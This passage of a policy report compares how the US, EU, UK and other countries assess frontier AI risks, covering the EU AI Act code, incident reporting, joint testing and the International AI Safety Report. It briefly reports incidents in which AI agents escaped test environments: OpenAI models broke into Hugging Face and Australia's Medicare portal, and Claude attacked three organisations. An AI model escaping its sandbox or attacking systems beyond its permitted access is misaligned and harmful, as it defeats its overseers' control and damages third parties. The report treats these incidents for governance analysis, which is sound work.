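A code of practice fills in the details of the Act. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it is complying with the law. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and has to show this by other means. Signatories send the AI Office a framework explaining how they manage the worst risks, and a report on each model at about the time they release it. They also report serious incidents within fixed periods, which start when the company becomes aware that its model may be involved:

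| Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the five-day limit had applied, the company would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, so Australia would still have depended on someone passing it on.

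These duties rely heavily on developers assessing themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues think that the freedom the code gives developers and the industry's role in writing technical standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also find that the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's responsibilities are clear. Both assumptions fail when a customer connects an agent to its own tools and the agent finds a new way to complete a task. Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which oversee many AI systems, and the AI Office, which oversees the underlying models.

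#### Alerts and forecasts

Two parts of the European system deal directly with where models are heading. The first is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. This means that people outside the government decide when to send an alert, though the Commission can still choose not to act on its own experts' warning.

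The second is a little-noticed part of the code. Developers sort some risks into tiers by how capable a model would have to be to cause them, and must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability. European officials can therefore collect forecasts from the people who know the training plans, and later check how accurate they were. Britain has to rely on developers to share the same information voluntarily.

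The law has been slower to affect other uses of AI. Binding laws can also be delayed when companies and governments are not ready for them. In June the EU postponed the law's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts and education, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The first test of European powers

The first serious use of the new powers concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

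In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the office sent the requests after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

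On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

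#### Whether research is exempt

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, so the companies have a straightforward defence. The exemption is sensible, because a developer that risked a fine for every failed safety test would run fewer tests.

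The Commission can answer in several ways. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that already sells a model arguably must still manage that model's risks when its own staff test it. A weaker argument is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the incidents involved Hugging Face's real computers. That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave the test.

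The strength of the Commission's case probably depends on which model was involved. An agent built on a released model is hard to describe as pure research, while one built on an unreleased model fits the exemption much better. If the companies win on that point, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but few over models that developers run internally, a gap MPs also found in British law in November. If the Commission wins, it will be able to ask about safety practices inside laboratories in California, which the companies would certainly resist in court.

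About five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the earliest likely start of a formal investigation. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 2.6-fold in that time. Investigations can't be fast because they have to be fair to the companies, so the EU will need testers to tell it what changes in the meantime.

### The three designs compared

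| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive orders and voluntary agreements | The AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Ministers' decision, with no statute |
| Staff and budget | $10 million a year for the centre, no permanent director, secret budgets elsewhere | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, many of them not technical | Over 100 technical experts, about £65 million a year promised in 2023 |
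| Access to models | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the June order | Documents and, if needed, the model itself, mainly after release | Voluntary, often before release, lost for 17 days in September |
| Methods | Classified cyber tests, outside benchmarks, few recent publications | Developers' own reports, outside contractors, expert alerts | The government's own cyber ranges, laboratory studies and safeguard tests, with many results published |
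| Foresight | A Pentagon committee, with a report due in January 2027 | Developers' estimates of when models will pass risk tiers | GO-Science's public scenarios |
| Effect on decisions | The June order and dated but voluntary commitments | Information requests, with formal investigations likely | Warnings to the Prime Minister and repairs to government systems, but no binding rules for developers |

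#### What each design buys

The American government learns of developments early. Anthropic and OpenAI told it first about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and Britain heard through the NSA. The American government is also a large customer, and can meet the companies and secure deadlines. These advantages come from having the companies nearby and have little to do with the design of the testing centre, which has a small budget and has stopped publishing. They also depend on the president. In less than two years, the same administration abolished its predecessor's rules, cut back its own proposal after lobbying and then gave the main decision to an intelligence agency.

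The European Union can require AI companies to provide information. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little, the EU's AI Office could send a formal request, and a company that ignores such a request or replies with false information risks a fine. Britain had to rely on goodwill and diplomacy in September. The EU has not yet shown that it can make good use of the answers. A developer's safety report may contain a mistake that only an experienced tester would notice, and the EU has fewer such testers than Britain.

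Britain can find out for itself what a model does. The AI Office would need evidence like AISI's results on Zero Energy and its estimates of the open-weight gap to challenge a company's account, and the American centre no longer publishes anything comparable. But Britain's ability depends on a supply of models that a developer, or the American government, can cut off without breaking any British law.

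The American centre has no powers over companies, but it still faced political interference. AISI's friendly reputation did not prevent the loss of access in September. Both cases are reasons to doubt some people's fear that AISI would see less if it had legal powers.

### What Britain could copy

Most of the EU's powers to obtain information from developers do not depend on having a large market. Parliament could require developers to answer AISI's questions, report incidents by the EU's deadlines, and estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. If it used the EU's definitions, a company could send the same report to Brussels and London. This would cost very little, and a company would have little reason to withdraw from Britain over a report it had already written. Britain also has experience of fining global companies, since the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom impose fines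 of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

An expert panel would be even easier to copy. A British version could have the right to send ministers a public alert and receive a written answer within, say, 30 days, so that ministers could not quietly ignore a warning. The panel would need access to some of AISI's confidential results, because otherwise it could only warn ministers about things that were already public.

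Britain could adopt the American practice of setting deadlines for commitments. Burnham's four principles for an international agreement would be easier to judge if each developer had named a date by which it would let in independent experts. A legal deadline for GO-Science's next scenarios would also help.

The EU's threat to restrict or recall a model would work less well in Britain. A company shut out of the EU loses a market of about 450 million people, while Britain has around 70 million. A recall could also weaken the British government's own cyber defences. Parliament could still create such a power for emergencies, but ministers would be unwise to rely on it in ordinary negotiations.

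Britain would find it even harder to copy the United States' position as host of the laboratories. It can't match the US government's buying power, and it has no control over what American law or secrecy rules allow a company to share. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, so a British inspection power would give more access to it than to OpenAI or Anthropic. That would be useful to AISI but somewhat unfair to Google, which might respond by moving its most sensitive work to California.

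## Other countries and shared international assessments

Most governments have neither America's laboratories nor the European Union's market, and few could afford an institute as large as AISI. Some follow where LLMs are heading more cheaply by funding academics, concentrating on one kind of testing, or splitting the work with other countries. Britain helps to run two of the shared projects, so ministers need to know how much of AISI's work Britain's allies could do.

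### Canada

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute* puts the initial budget at C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what British ministers promised AISI.

Much of the money pays for research outside government. The Government of Canada's briefing note *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* explains that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages one of two research streams. It funded ten high-risk projects in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation, and later two longer collaborations. The government's *Grants and Contributions* register records a C$27 million agreement for safety research that runs until March 2029. In the other stream, the Canadian AI Safety Institute carries out government-directed projects, including joint tests with other countries.

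Grants give Canada access to experts it could not hire, but the researchers choose the questions, and none of them has to set aside other work to test a new model when it comes out. Canada may be correcting this. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the new national strategy provides C$50 million to expand the institute, with a focus on emerging risks, technical research and transparent model evaluations.

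#### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of the think tank wrote the summary, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

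Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow (five possibilities), whether people can reliably control the systems (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). That gives 30 combinations. GO-Science had looked for a varied set, but they mostly picked extreme futures that governments had neglected. Three of their five scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in most or all mental tasks.

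| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of human level overall, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War between the powers that own them | Cooperate to prevent conflict |
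| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Ensure that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody can control | Human extinction | Prevent anyone from building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a sound reason for security officials to study such futures, but the number of ASI scenarios does not indicate how likely ASI is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control an ASI developed this quickly, but they included scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome.

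The workshop's main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the whole range of scenarios. The summary divides policies into "no regrets" actions, such as incident monitoring and whistleblower protection, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one of them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest implementing both as soon as possible, rather than keeping the necessary bets in reserve as planners normally would, because there may be no time later.

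However, some of the bets conflict. Those suggested for AI Stall include removing regulations that slow adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on how far societies adopt AI. A government can draft both policies but cannot follow both, so it still needs a way to tell which future is approaching. Participants evidently saw this problem, because in the closing session they asked for objective milestones and for agreed responses to each.

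The summary records no decision that changed as a result of the workshop. Several participants said it was the first time such a mix of people had discussed these questions, which may have been the day's main benefit. The summary was also slow to appear. It came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, and parts of it are already dated. In Precarious Precipice, agents in 2030 complete tasks that take an expert "several hours or days", but by METR's estimate the best public models could already do this by November 2026. Still, the workshop took 30 people only a day, so it could be repeated every year.

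### Singapore

Singapore has treated foresight as a permanent job of government for much longer. Its Ministry of Defence took up scenario planning in the 1980s, drawing on methods from the oil company Shell. The government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995 and added the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 to look for surprises that ordinary planning would miss. A standing office can revise its scenarios when events make them out of date, whereas GO-Science has to start a new project to do the same.

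Singapore is better known abroad for testing AI. It specialises in testing applications, the products that companies build on top of a model, which suits a country that mostly uses other people's models. Its free testing software, Moonshot, comes with many public benchmarks installed, and its government has published a starter kit for testing applications based on LLMs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for testers from an international network of institutes, illustrates the kit's approach with recruitment software. One employer may mainly want to avoid missing good candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones, so the same software could pass one employer's test and fail the other's.

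UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole system instead of the model alone. The institute says testers should identify the risks of the system's particular use, build a realistic environment, and measure both the result and how the system reached it.

British sector regulators could use these methods. The medicines regulator needs to know whether a diagnostic product works in a hospital, and it can't learn that by testing whether the underlying model can attack a network. But application tests show little about what the next generation of models will be able to do, so Singapore's approach would complement AISI's work without replacing it.

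### Australia and China

Australia shows that a government can start testing models before it has its own institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes how Australia borrowed researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, for the joint test in February 2025. Australia later agreed with Canada to exchange methods, tools and evaluations, and planned to open its own institute in the first half of 2026, according to the department. But technical skill did not help when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, because the institute learned of it so late.

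China has frontier laboratories but is outside the network that Australia, Canada and Singapore belong to. It has built its own tools, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a framework for managing frontier risks developed by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. The second version of the framework appeared in July 2026. British researchers can read such work, but they have no joint exercise in which to compare results with the people who wrote it.

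### The International AI Safety Report

China does take part in the other shared project, a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and staff at AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

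More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. Governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate panel line by line. They cannot remove sentences from the AI report, but none has formally accepted its findings either.

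The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, though many American researchers and companies contributed. The testing network includes the United States but not China. Britain is in both, which makes it a useful go-between.

The report usually sets out experts' competing views or gives a range, and doesn't try to settle their disagreements. For example, it cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. A minister learns more from those two figures than from a compromise such as "possible".

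#### Four trajectories to 2030

For capabilities, the 2026 edition uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | The speed of airliners, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer but struggles to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
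| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks | Computing power per chip, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The paper describes all four as plausible and finds little agreement on which is most likely. The last three closely resemble GO-Science's slow, continued and take-off trajectories. Officials should not treat this resemblance as independent confirmation, because both pieces of work relied on METR's time horizons.

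The report's key points include a forecast that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the report later estimates growth of roughly 3,000-fold by then if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The two figures probably just start from different years, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold over three years and 3,125-fold over five. An official who quoted only the first figure would be giving a number about 25 times smaller than the second.

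A bigger problem is that the International AI Safety Report 2026 went out of date quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025. It projected that models would complete software tasks lasting several hours, with 80% reliability, by 2027, but models passed three hours on that measure in April 2026, two months after publication. It also cited experts who gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on the FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

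Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow. They published the first of two shorter updates in 2025. These help, but a reviewed document written by a large international team will always be less current than AISI's own tests. The report is more useful to ministers for checking whether AISI's broad view of the risks is unusual.

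### Testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) does more practical work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The network ran three joint exercises in its first nine months. In the first, members tested a model on both Moonshot and AISI's Inspect to see how well the two tools worked together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which compared safety across languages. The third and largest, in July 2025, covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the two parts of this third exercise.

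Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material into their own languages. Two other models judged whether the first two had behaved safely, and people in each country checked those judgements.

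In English the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases, and the better model's highest score in any language was about 57%. The best scores in an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

The AI judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with human reviewers 23% of the time and the other 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the first judge's mistakes had been lenient, an agent that behaved safely 40% of the time would have scored 63%. A regulator could easily approve a product based on that score. This is the clearest case of countries learning more by working together, because a single institute would have struggled to check the judges in nine languages.

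Britain led the cyber part. Testers in Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on the same public tasks, ten times each, then changed one setting at a time. Other members helped to read the transcripts, which showed that the models had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures.

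Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not hold for better models, and a year later AISI found that higher limits did change the results for frontier models. The shared method of raising the limit until further increases stop helping has held up better than the original finding.

The network completed its first agreed guidance in July 2026, 20 months after it was founded. Some of the advice is sensible, such as checking automatic marks against human ones on a representative sample. The guidance also recommends marking every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, or the interpretation of results, so it would not apply to AISI's Zero Energy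 range, its searches for jailbreaks or any trial with laboratory novices. Members plan to work on agents next.

### What countries can and cannot share

Joint work saves money and improves methods, and it may spare companies what CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* calls a patchwork of overlapping and competing tests. Britain has much to offer its partners. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that after AISI evaluated Claude Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from it.

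The most sensitive findings are much harder to share. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on weapons and successful jailbreaks. This is right, but it means governments can't use the network to exchange some of the results they most need. The warning about weaknesses in cryptography reached Britain through its intelligence relationship with the United States. Four of the Five Eyes allies belong to the network, so they could share more among themselves without waiting for the other members.

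Countries also worry about different things. The 2026 safety report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the first edition included. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western states and companies dominate AI governance and often sideline other countries' priorities. The African Union's AI strategy, for example, lists environmental harm among its four main types of risk, partly because data centres may threaten water supplies. The United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, may cover more of these concerns. British ministers would still need their own assessment of, say, how AI affects the National Health Service.

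Early access to models is the hardest thing for allies to share, because they all depend on the same supplier. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government, then in its last weeks, asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) discussed Washington's change of course the following month.

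In September Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, reports that the US government had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI and dropped the request in October. An order like the one in June cuts off Canada and Singapore as well as Britain, so neither country could have shared access with Britain.

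A larger network might even make this worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes an argument that the US government could see a British-led group of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The United States is a member, which weakens that argument, but its testing centre now publishes little that the others could use.

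Testing open-weight models avoids most of these difficulties. Any member can download one on the day of its release without asking the US government or the developer, and the members could divide the tests between them. AISI and its American counterpart did something similar in July with Kimi K3. If Britain ran the cyber tests and Singapore tested applications and languages, ministers in every member country could know within weeks what capabilities criminals had just gained. They would still depend on American companies to learn which capabilities were coming next.
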